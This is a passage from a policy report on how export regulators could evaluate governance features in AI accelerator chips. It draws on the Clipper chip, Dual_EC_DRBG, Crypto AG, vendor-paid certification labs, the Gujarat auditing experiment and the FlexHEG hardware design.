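The count includes some wrong matches and omits some real vulnerabilities. The researchers could have made the matching more precise, but only by losing a disproportionate number of true matches. A match on product version also does not establish that the flaw was in the evaluated part. And a passport's certificate may not name the chip inside, so comparing titles can miss a flaw that the passport inherits from its chip. Janovsky and colleagues built a second tool that finds products with inherited flaws by following references from one certificate to another. A chip regulator could avoid this problem by requiring each certificate to list the other certified parts the product depends on.

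Most importantly, the database contains only flaws that someone has found and reported. EUCLEAK was missing from all statistics until September 2024, so for 14 years the affected chips appeared to have fewer flaws than they did. The sample also contains no classified evaluations, so it can help compare commercial certificates with each other but not commercial laboratories with the NSA.

### The Clipper chip

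The best-documented flaw in an NSA design was in the Clipper chip, a device that closely resembles an AI chip with a governance feature. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in April 1993 to encrypt telephone calls with a strong NSA cipher called Skipjack, while letting the government listen when it had legal authority. Before two chips could talk, each had to send a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field containing an encrypted copy of the conversation's key, which investigators could recover with the help of two agencies that held the necessary secrets. A chip would refuse to decrypt a call until it had received a valid field. This escrow feature served the government and could work against the person holding the device.

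Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could defeat the Clipper chip's key escrow. He tested a prototype card from the same chip family through its normal interface, without opening the hardware or breaking the cipher. Each transmission included a field from which the government could recover the session key. The receiving chip could check this field only by a 16-bit checksum, so a meaningless field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a user could find one that passed in less than an hour. The two parties could then use the NSA's encryption while the government recovered only random bits from the field.

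The flaw became public about a year after the government announced the chip. Blaze credits another researcher, Ken Shirriff, with pointing out in an internet newsgroup in January 1994 that the checksum might be vulnerable.

The NSA may not have missed anything. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (2 June 1994) maintains that government researchers "recognized and accepted" that a user willing to take substantial time and trouble could nullify the feature. A more technical NIST fact sheet, forwarded to a mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), describes the attacks as "fully understood" when the NSA designed the chip.

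The fact sheet also explains why the checksum was so short. Industry had opposed any checksum, and finally accepted one on condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The key took 80 bits. The designers had first allowed 25 bits for the chip's identity number, but raised this to 32 to accommodate several manufacturers, which left 16 for the checksum. If they had given those seven extra bits to the checksum instead, a search would have taken 128 times as long, increasing the 28 minutes in Blaze's draft to about 60 hours.

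NIST's account is plausible, and the length of the checksum was public before Blaze tested it. But NIST gave this account only after the *New York Times* had reported the flaw on its front page. The fact sheet also says that the NSA had already strengthened the production cards, but this is weaker evidence of foresight because Blaze had sent the agency his paper in April.

Neither explanation is reassuring about governance features. If the NSA overlooked the weakness, its experts missed a flaw that an outsider found through the device's ordinary interface. If the agency knew about the weakness and accepted it, the evaluation worked, but people who relied on the feature could not learn how easily it could be defeated until Blaze published his findings.

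The agency's reason for accepting the risk would not apply to AI chips either. NIST argued that nobody would wait 28 minutes for a telephone call to begin. That is fair for telephones, but the prototype card was for email and stored files, where a half-hour delay matters much less. The delay would hardly matter to a state that wanted to remove a usage limit from an accelerator. A certificate should therefore record any weakness the authority has accepted and the use it was accepted for, even if only the regulator can read that part.

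Clipper's other functions held up much better. Blaze found no way for an outsider to read users' messages. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full cipher. The NSA had long experience of protecting users from eavesdroppers, whereas the escrow feature that failed had to resist the user. Clipper is only one case, and it was not a Type 1 product because it was meant for unclassified traffic, but it is a reason to doubt that skill in evaluating encryptors transfers automatically to governance features.

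### Declassified histories and wartime losses

The NSA's declassified histories describe flaws that were found only after equipment was in use. An internal NSA article from 1972, released in 2007, recounts the discovery of the problem now called TEMPEST. During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an encryption machine his company supplied to the military caused spikes on an oscilloscope across the laboratory. In a demonstration in New York, Bell's engineers recovered about three-quarters of the machine's messages from a building about 80 feet away.

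The Army's Signal Corps chose not to modify the machines and instead told commanders to control the area around them. After the war people forgot the problem, and the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 in the same model. The manufacturer had found the flaw by accident, and the military's remedy depended on whoever held the machine being willing to protect it. The episode predates the NSA, created in 1952, and is a poor guide to how the agency works now.

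Government evaluation did better in a later case. In 1993 the government published the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA had designed. The agency then found a weakness it had missed before release, and the government issued a corrected version in 1995 without explaining the problem. The French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original in 1998, so the agency was several years ahead of the open literature.

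Other well-known losses had little to do with design. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a Navy intelligence ship carrying several cipher machines and their manuals. The designers had expected an enemy to capture some machines, so they relied on keys that changed regularly. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967, and his spy ring operated until the FBI arrested him in 1985. Historians generally believe the Soviets also obtained what North Korea had captured, which would have given them both the machines and the keys to read the traffic.

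Leaving out the Pueblo and Walker losses would be too generous to government evaluation, even though they don't count as flaws that evaluators missed, because the ciphers did what their designers claimed. Walker went undetected for more than 17 years despite the rules for keys and people that accompany Type 1 equipment, which is longer than EUCLEAK went unnoticed. The closest equivalent to Walker for an AI chip would be an employee who copied location keys at the factory.

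### Why published failures are not failure rates

Suppose that a product still has n flaws after evaluation, that someone discovers each one with probability d, and that the discoverer publishes it with probability p. The expected number of published flaws is then n × d × p. For illustration, a commercial chip with 4 remaining flaws, a 50% chance of discovery for each and an 80% chance of publication once discovered would have 1.6 expected published flaws. A classified device with 20 remaining flaws, a 40% chance of discovery and a 2% chance of publication would have 0.16, a tenth as many, even though it has five times as many remaining flaws.

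The real values are unknown, but the difference in p must be large. Anyone can buy a YubiKey, and the ROCA researchers needed only public keys. University researchers also advance their careers by publishing such results. An outsider cannot lawfully buy a Type 1 encryptor to take apart, and the people most likely to find a flaw in one work either for the NSA, which would fix it, or for a foreign intelligence service, which would exploit it. Neither would disclose the flaw publicly.

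The exception arose in unusual circumstances. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA, which wanted the public to accept key escrow, gave him the prototype cards hoping he would find interesting uses for them. To his surprise, it also agreed that he could publish the results. Some AT&T executives objected to his paper because AT&T was selling a product based on the chip, but Bell Labs management defended it. Without that access and support, even this flaw might have remained a suspicion in a newsgroup.

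Declassified government records are also a selective sample. An agency can more easily disclose a weakness it corrected decades ago than one still present in equipment its allies use. These records may therefore overstate how often agencies found their own mistakes.

There is some direct evidence that government evaluation is deep, at least in cryptography. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his company's team had designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s to resist differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that academic researchers did not publish until about 1990. The team had kept the method secret after talking to the NSA. The NSA's early involvement in Type 1 designs also suggests that its evaluation is deep.

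The NSA therefore probably examines an encryptor more deeply than a FIPS 140-3 laboratory examines a module. It is much less certain that the NSA goes deeper than European laboratories working at AVA_VAN.5. Those laboratories routinely open and attack chips, whereas the public evidence of the NSA's lead is decades old and mostly concerns mathematics. EUCLEAK shows that the European laboratories can miss a serious flaw for years, but nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA would have caught it.

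### Evidence that would allow a fair comparison

The NSA could publish, without naming products, how many devices it evaluated in a period, how many days its experts spent attacking them, and how many serious flaws they found before and after certification. Laboratories and certification bodies could publish the same totals, which they rarely do now. These totals would supply the missing denominators for calculating flaw rates, although the two groups evaluate different products and simpler products will tend to look better.

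A fairer comparison would have an NSA team and a commercial laboratory evaluate the same chip separately, with the same documents and the same amount of time. The overlap between their findings would also give an estimate of how many flaws both had missed. Suppose the NSA finds 12 flaws and the laboratory finds 8, with 6 on both lists. The NSA found 6 of the laboratory's 8, or 75%, which suggests that its 12 are about 75% of the total and that the chip has about 16. By the same reasoning, the laboratory found about half. Together they found 14, so they missed about two.

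This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy flaws and overlook the hard ones, so the estimate will be too low. A flaw like EUCLEAK, which dozens of evaluations missed, would probably appear on neither list.

Planting flaws in a test version of the chip avoids that problem, because the people who planted them know the total. However, they can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and they would need to plant many, because if the NSA found 16 of 20 and the laboratory found 11, the difference could still be chance. The NSA would also be reluctant to share its score with outsiders. It might agree to report the result in confidence to the Commerce Department, which would learn how the two teams performed on a governance feature but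 not which secret techniques the NSA had used.

To get evidence about Type 1 equipment itself, the government could declassify a random sample of retired encryptors and their evaluation reports, and invite academic researchers to attack the devices. The sample would have to be random because an agency that chose the devices itself would favor those that had done well. The researchers could then compare the flaws they found with the ones the NSA had recorded at the time. Because attack techniques have improved over the decades, they should count a flaw as missed only if the evaluators could have found it with the methods of their day.

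## Who pays the evaluator and whom the evaluator serves

A skilled evaluator may still pass a weak product if rejecting it would be against the evaluator's own interests. A laboratory that fails a customer's chip may lose the customer, and an intelligence agency that reports a flaw may lose a way into an adversary's computers. Both conflicts of interest matter for AI chips, because the Commerce Department, the vendor and the buyer want different things from the same evaluation.

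### The argument against vendor payment

In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by Willis Ware recommended that experts working for the authority responsible for a computer system should inspect it, for as long as that authority saw fit. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, describe how later schemes moved away from this. The NSA carried out the evaluations under the Orange Book, the security standard that grew out of Ware's report. Under FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, the vendor selects and pays a commercial laboratory. The argument against this arrangement has four premises:

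1. The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it.
2. Vendors prefer a laboratory that will give their product an easy pass.
3. Laboratories depend on vendors coming back.
4. Buyers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a lenient one.

If all four are true, lenient laboratories gain customers and thorough ones lose them.

The vendor is the laboratory's client, and Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to favour a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. The maker of an encryptor has some reason to resist that temptation, since its customers suffer if someone breaks the product and may then buy elsewhere. The maker of an AI chip has less reason, because its customers lose nothing when location verification fails, and some would pay extra for a chip on which it fails.

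There is less evidence on repeat business. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business. Credit ratings offer a better test, because the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of how two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, rated the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

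Buyers have trouble judging quality under both commercial and government evaluation. In the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004), a panellist recalls that people thought the C2 rating from the NSA's Orange Book evaluations "meant something, but it didn't". A chip regulator is in a better position to judge quality than most buyers because it can demand the full laboratory report and hire someone who understands it.

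Vendor-paid laboratories find flaws. In a survey from around 2002, NIST reported that laboratories found security flaws in 80 of 164 cryptographic modules during testing. But a vendor can often correct such flaws before the certificate is issued, so reporting them usually just delays certification. A flaw in an accelerator's silicon might require a new version of the chip and months of lost sales, and the laboratory would be under much more pressure to overlook it.

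The vendor that pays the laboratory also decides what the laboratory examines. IBM's 4758 bank module earned the highest FIPS 140 level for its hardware and core software, but Murdoch and colleagues explain that the evaluation left out the program that enforced the banks' rules about keys. That program let an attacker create two short keys, find both by trial (which took two days in 2001), and join them into one long key. The module would export its other long keys encrypted under this one, so the attacker could read them without setting off the tamper sensors.

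### How often authorities use the safeguards

Defenders of vendor payment point to four safeguards: accreditation, government review of each report, the threat of losing a licence, and reputation. Suppose that a lenient report preserves future work worth B to the laboratory, and that the authority will discover the leniency and withdraw a licence worth L with probability q. The threat of losing the licence then deters leniency only if qL exceeds B. If B is $200,000 and L is $5 million, q has to exceed 4%.

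The record suggests q is lower than that. In 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no authority that had revoked an evaluation laboratory's licence. They did not claim to have searched every scheme, and a laboratory in trouble can withdraw before it is expelled. But few laboratories are likely to fear a penalty that specialists in the field have never seen used.

Authorities routinely use accreditation and review to oversee laboratories. Assessors periodically visit every accredited laboratory, but these visits aren't meant to establish whether a particular report is true. Government reviewers read every FIPS 140-3 submission and can send it back with questions, as they did with Amazon's Nitro card. They can catch a contradiction or a missing test, but they can't tell from a document whether the laboratory's best engineer stopped work a week early.

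Review of a laboratory's work can be relied on only where a rule requires it. When Murdoch and colleagues investigated the insecure Ingenico PIN terminal, they could not find out which laboratory had tested it and were refused a copy of the report. No government certifier had taken part, so nobody could threaten the laboratory's licence.

A laboratory's reputation can suffer only after a failure becomes public and people connect it with that laboratory, which can take a long time. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a paper on businesses that certify others, notes that credit rating agencies were slower than the market to recognise Enron's insolvency in 2001. Enron's investors could watch its share price, but flaws in a security chip can stay hidden for 14 years, as EUCLEAK did.

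Vendor money does less harm when the government controls the people doing the work. From 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearances examined its equipment under GCHQ's supervision. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security, and its 2019 report sharply criticised Huawei's engineering. Huawei kept paying for evaluations that damaged its business because it could not choose another evaluator.

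### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a more general remedy with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

The system already had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, and made auditing firms leave a plant after three years. It could also decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000.

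The researchers chose about half of 473 plants at random and placed them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

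Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The evidence that auditors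 became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also doubt that any single change would work well alone. For example, a plant that can still choose its auditor will reward a lenient one even if the money comes from a central pool.

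### What carries over to chips

Accreditation and the threat of decertification had not kept Gujarat's auditors honest, which is the most useful result for chip certification. The same firms behaved better once their clients could no longer hire or dismiss them. There is no obvious reason why security laboratories would be different, although Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

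Back-checks would be harder to use for chip evaluations than for pollution readings. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading in a day, and a large difference is good evidence that the first reading was wrong. Repeating a chip evaluation takes months, and if the second laboratory finds a flaw that the first missed, the first may have been lenient or unlucky.

There would also be far fewer evaluations to check. With a 20% chance of a back-check each time, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of being back-checked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while a laboratory that passes two weak chips in a year has only a 36% chance. Planting flaws in a test chip would help here too. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and watches whether the agent reports it.

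Random assignment also needs many evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 auditing firms worked at the plants, but few laboratories could attack a modern accelerator in depth. If there were three, a vendor would get the same one again a third of the time, and each laboratory would know that it would soon be assigned that vendor again. A flat fee suits routine measurement better than a search for unknown flaws, because a laboratory can keep more of the fee by searching less.

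The plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. A chip vendor would respond the same way only if it believed Commerce would block exports of a chip that failed.

The Commerce Department already has some rules about who may test exported chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective from 15 January, lets exporters apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China if an independent laboratory in the United States has verified their performance. According to JD Supra, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, meet conflict-of-interest requirements, and choose the sample itself. Letting the laboratory choose is sensible because an exporter could otherwise submit unusually slow chips. But measuring a chip's speed is more like measuring pollution than searching for a way around location verification, so the rule is a better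 precedent for keeping evaluators independent than for how thoroughly they should test.

### An evaluator that also spies

A government agency doesn't need to please a vendor, but it may want to exploit a flaw itself. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, citing internal intelligence histories, reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The NSA helped design weakened algorithms for the machines. The German service sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

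The customers were governments with their own cryptographers, and some grew suspicious. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its messages. The company sent a mathematician who was secretly working with the intelligence agencies, and he persuaded the Argentines that their main machines were still unbreakable. So government buyers may also be unable to judge the quality of what they buy, even when they have reason to suspect a problem.

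Crypto AG was a manufacturer, so the case is better evidence of what intelligence agencies are willing to do than of how they evaluate. A closer parallel to certification is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the NSA promoted and NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result.

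The generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

An eavesdropper who sees one full output can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 values for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying each candidate by d gives a candidate for the next secret number, and the eavesdropper can identify the right one by checking them against a little more output. The eavesdropper can then predict everything the generator produces, including encryption keys.

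Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 without claiming that anyone knew d. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using the generator that month and dropped it the following year. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, because nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d.

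Testing by vendor-paid laboratories did not protect against the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. Vendors seeking FIPS 140-2 validation had to use the standard's published points P and Q, and a tester who compared a module's outputs with the correct answers would have found nothing wrong. A compromised standard can therefore put the same weakness into products from many vendors, all with genuine certificates.

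Others can also exploit the weakness. In December 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its firewalls. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced Q in 2012, which would have let anyone who knew the matching d read traffic the firewalls encrypted.

The NSA and the Commerce Department both want a governance feature that the chip's holder cannot defeat, but their interests could diverge over the rest of the chip. Suppose the NSA found a firmware flaw that let a holder disable location checks and also let an outsider read the chip's memory. Telling the vendor would protect the feature and American customers, but the NSA would lose a way into Chinese data centres. The US government has a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Commerce takes part in it, but the NSA runs its secretariat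 and most of its decisions are secret.

People who favour NSA evaluation reply that an agency that spies knows about attacks that nobody else can warn against. The Data Encryption Standard supports them, because it resisted differential cryptanalysis before outsiders knew about that attack. But in 1978 a Senate committee reported that the NSA had also convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Twenty years later a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one of the standard's 56-bit keys by brute force in under three days.

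### China's summons of Nvidia

A foreign government may distrust a governance feature however well it works, as China's response to American chips shows. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had designed the H20, which was already on sale, for the Chinese market under American export limits. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator's reasons were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) interpreted the remark about lawmakers as a reference to the Chip Security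 Act, which Congress had not passed.

Nvidia denied the allegation. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on the company's blog, Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and used the Clipper chip as a warning. Reber distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls.

The distinction between software that customers choose to run and a hidden switch in the hardware is becoming harder to maintain. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described Nvidia's location software as an optional update. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software, so that the Commerce Department can audit where their chips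 are. Those customers would no longer decide whether to run it, though it would still not be a hidden switch in the hardware.

The summons is evidence of official distrust, but not of a backdoor in the H20. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helps with that. Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia* reports that Nvidia said in an August 2026 filing that it had sold China few H200 chips because the Chinese government restricts such sales, but the article does not give Beijing's reasons. Security specialists told TRT World that location verification need not compromise a chip's integrity or its customers' confidentiality, and they are probably right. But a Chinese buyer would want to check that for itself, and an NSA certificate would be very unlikely to persuade it.

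### Accepting another country's evaluation

Allied governments have had to decide when to trust each other's evaluations of encryptors and other security products. They usually test the products again when secrets are at stake.

| Arrangement | Who evaluates | What other members accept |
|---|---|---|
| EU Council | The maker's national authority, then one from another member state | Encryptors for EU classified information |
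| NATO | A national authority, then NATO's own evaluation agency | Encryptors for NATO's more sensitive classified information |
| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement | A laboratory and certifier in one country | Certificates up to EAL2, or under a jointly written protection profile |
| EUCC | A laboratory and certification body in one EU country | Certificates at every level the scheme offers, throughout the EU |

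The EU Council's rules require a second evaluation by a member state that took no part in designing or manufacturing the product. Only a few member states have qualified authorities. The Council or its Secretary-General then approves the product. A backdoor would have to get past two agencies that answer to different governments, although those governments are allies and may share intelligence.

NATO's joint evaluation agency, SECAN, evaluates encryptors for the alliance's more sensitive traffic before the Military Committee approves them. All members therefore share the same evaluator, but SECAN has long operated from the United States in close association with the NSA. A member worried about American backdoors would find this less reassuring than the EU's arrangement.

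Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, more than thirty countries, not including China, accept each other's certificates without repeating the evaluation. In 2014 they lowered the highest level they generally recognize from EAL4 to EAL2, with an exception for products evaluated under protection profiles that several countries have written together. EAL2 requires vulnerability analysis only at level AVA_VAN.2, which is much weaker testing than a governance feature would need against attacks by a state.

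EUCC shows that countries can accept each other's deeper evaluations when they share laws and attack methods and inspect each other's certification bodies. The United States and China do none of these things. A second evaluation by Chinese experts might ease China's fear of a backdoor, but it would also give those experts design documents that could help China defeat the feature. The United States would agree only if the feature could withstand an attacker who knew the whole design.

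### A design that every party can check

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would enclose an AI accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second, secure processor. All data going to and from the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the accelerator.

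The mechanism would have to resist tampering by states, and it would be fully open source so that any government or customer could look for backdoors. In Type 1 practice, by contrast, the NSA keeps even the requirements secret. Publishing the design would give little help to an attacker who can steal documents or reconstruct a chip from images, and it would let many more experts search for flaws. The keys in each device would stay secret.

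FlexHEG also divides control over updates. The secure processor would install new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it. If five of seven had to sign, four could not impose a rule over the objections of the other three. But the chip might need an update every three months to keep running, in which case three governments could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. They also want owners to be able to review anything the device sends out.

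An open design would also help in ordinary disputes. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that asked courts to rely on a system's certification while withholding the reports from customers who disputed a transaction. If a company's chips failed a location check and Commerce accused the company of moving them, a secret evaluation would leave it in the same position as those customers. With an open design, the company could hire its own expert to examine it.

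However, an open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for the secure processors and cases monitored to every party's satisfaction, perhaps with random inspections, but leave the details for later. A companion memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), does not cover how to secure the assembly chain, which it treats as out of scope.

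Random inspection would protect an export regulator better than a customer. A few unlocked accelerators would hardly matter to the regulator, but one compromised chip in the right data centre could be enough for a spy. If a factory has altered 1% of the chips, taking apart 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the inspectors can recognise the change. If an intelligence agency has altered only 10 chips in a batch of 100,000, the same inspection has about a 3% chance of finding one.

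The open part would also exclude the accelerator, since Nvidia or AMD would be unlikely to publish the design of its main product. A government that suspected a remote switch inside the accelerator could not confirm or rule it out by reading the secure processor's code. The secure processor might block the signal that operates such a switch, because it controls the accelerator's connections to the outside. Evaluators would have to test whether it blocks every route, including radio signals and disturbances on the power supply, and buyers would want to choose those evaluators themselves.

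## Estimating throughput and cost for the accelerator market

Even skilled, independent evaluators can't support an export rule unless they can keep up with new chips. In the 1980s, the NSA evaluated commercial computer systems itself. Private laboratories later took over most of the work and evaluated many more products, but they still depended on a small government office to approve the results.

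### The NSA's computer security centre

The Defense Department set up a computer security centre within the NSA in 1981 and published the Orange Book two years later. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is the main source for this history. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led security engineering at Microsoft.

The Orange Book sorted products into classes. A C2 system controls which users can open which files and keeps a log of what they do. A B1 system also labels classified data and keeps it from users without clearance. Classes B2, B3 and A1 require progressively stronger designs, with formal verification of the design at A1. The centre expected vendors to reach C2 quickly and then move up to B2 and beyond. Few did, as totals from Lipner's yearly figures show:

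| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |
| All classes | 76 |

The centre completed an average of about five evaluations a year. It completed only 20 from 1984 to 1990, and its highest annual total was 17, in 1994. Some vendors had several versions of one product evaluated, so the number of distinct products was smaller than the number of evaluations.

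These figures understate what the NSA could have done, because vendors submitted few products at B2 and above, which Lipner attributes largely to weak demand. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, abandoned its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a consulting firm. Evaluations became more common after a 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems.

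An export rule would create demand in the same way, but it could lead to disputes like the centre's over what the requirements mean. An early draft of the Orange Book named real systems as examples of each class, but the centre dropped the examples, so its evaluators had to interpret the text without them. For instance, the book required controls on "named objects", and vendors and evaluators argued over whether these included the channels that programs use to exchange messages. Their online forum collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

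Evaluators also began to demand much fuller design documents than the book required for the lower classes. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not help the engineers. Lipner's account leans towards the vendors here, because evaluators need to understand a system's design to judge it. The Commerce Department could still avoid some of these arguments by publishing worked examples. For example, it could specify that a chip's debugging port and the firmware that reads its usage counter both belong to the governance feature.

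### The move to commercial laboratories

The NSA's centre accepted products only from American vendors, and other countries set up their own evaluation schemes. American companies that wanted to sell in Europe then had to go through two evaluations. *Common Criteria Evaluations in the US* (Caplan and Stuart) describes a trial programme that let commercial laboratories do the evaluations, then a new idea in the United States. In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed NIAP to run a permanent scheme. By 2006 vendors could choose among ten accredited laboratories, though the NSA still had to test anything above EAL4 (GAO 2006).

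The new scheme produced far more certificates. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that the number of evaluated products rose from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006. That is about 26 a year, or five times the Orange Book's average. The laboratories were one reason for the increase, and another was a federal policy that required national security systems to use evaluated products from July 2002. The laboratories also did less demanding work than the NSA had done at B2 and above.

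Vendors joined the queue faster than they left it. About 20 products were in evaluation in fiscal year 2002, and 142 in February 2006. GAO does not give an average waiting time in its text, but Little's law provides a rough one. The law relates the average number of items in a process, L, to the rate at which they arrive, λ, and the average time each one spends there, W:

L = λW

Between five and seven products entered evaluation each month, so W was between 142/7 and 142/5, or about 20 to 28 months. The law assumes that arrivals and departures roughly balance, which they did not here, so the result is approximate.

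People involved in the scheme gave shorter times. Shostack's *Common Criteria* quotes an article in which Schaffer, defending the scheme against its critics, cited laboratories' figures of $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2. A UT Austin lecture, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, repeats those figures and gives $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reports that a director at the network equipment maker Cisco considered 10 to 18 months common and six months about right.

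Estimates of how long an evaluation takes differ partly because people start counting at different points. GAO found that laboratories count from the day they sign a contract, whereas vendors count from the day they decide to seek evaluation. Vendors take about six months on average to prepare the documents. A regulator that sets a deadline for chip makers should use the vendors' measure, because it includes everything that must happen before a product is certified.

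The delays affected what agencies could buy. Of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the approved list did not have the latest versions, and 7 said it lacked products they needed. In Nextgov's *DOD must fix product security evaluation process, officials say* (2008), a senior Defense Department official complained that the military services too often reanalysed products that NIAP had already certified. If the Commerce Department plans to have government experts re-examine every laboratory result, it should include that time in its estimates from the start.

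The main constraint was a shortage of the validators NIAP employed to check the laboratories' work, so adding laboratories would not have removed it. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005. Many others were close to retirement, and recent graduates did not find the job attractive. New validators needed 12 to 24 months to become proficient. In mid-2006 NIAP told its international partners that it would continue with much less funding, concentrate on medium- and high-assurance products, and start charging fees.

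Schaffer said that every product evaluated so far had passed. This was partly because vendors could fix flaws during the evaluation, and officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But a vendor could also withdraw a flawed feature from the evaluation and still get a certificate for the rest of the product. A chip regulator would have to forbid this for governance features.

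### Delays in NSA-certified equipment

Equipment makers often say that Type 1 certification takes years and costs millions of dollars. Some of them sell an alternative, and the NSA does not publish figures to check these claims against. Their totals may also include the cost of designing the product to meet the requirements, which is much larger than the cost of evaluating it. The operating system kernel INTEGRITY-178B took more than fifteen months to evaluate with the NSA's help, so "years" is plausible for a complicated device.

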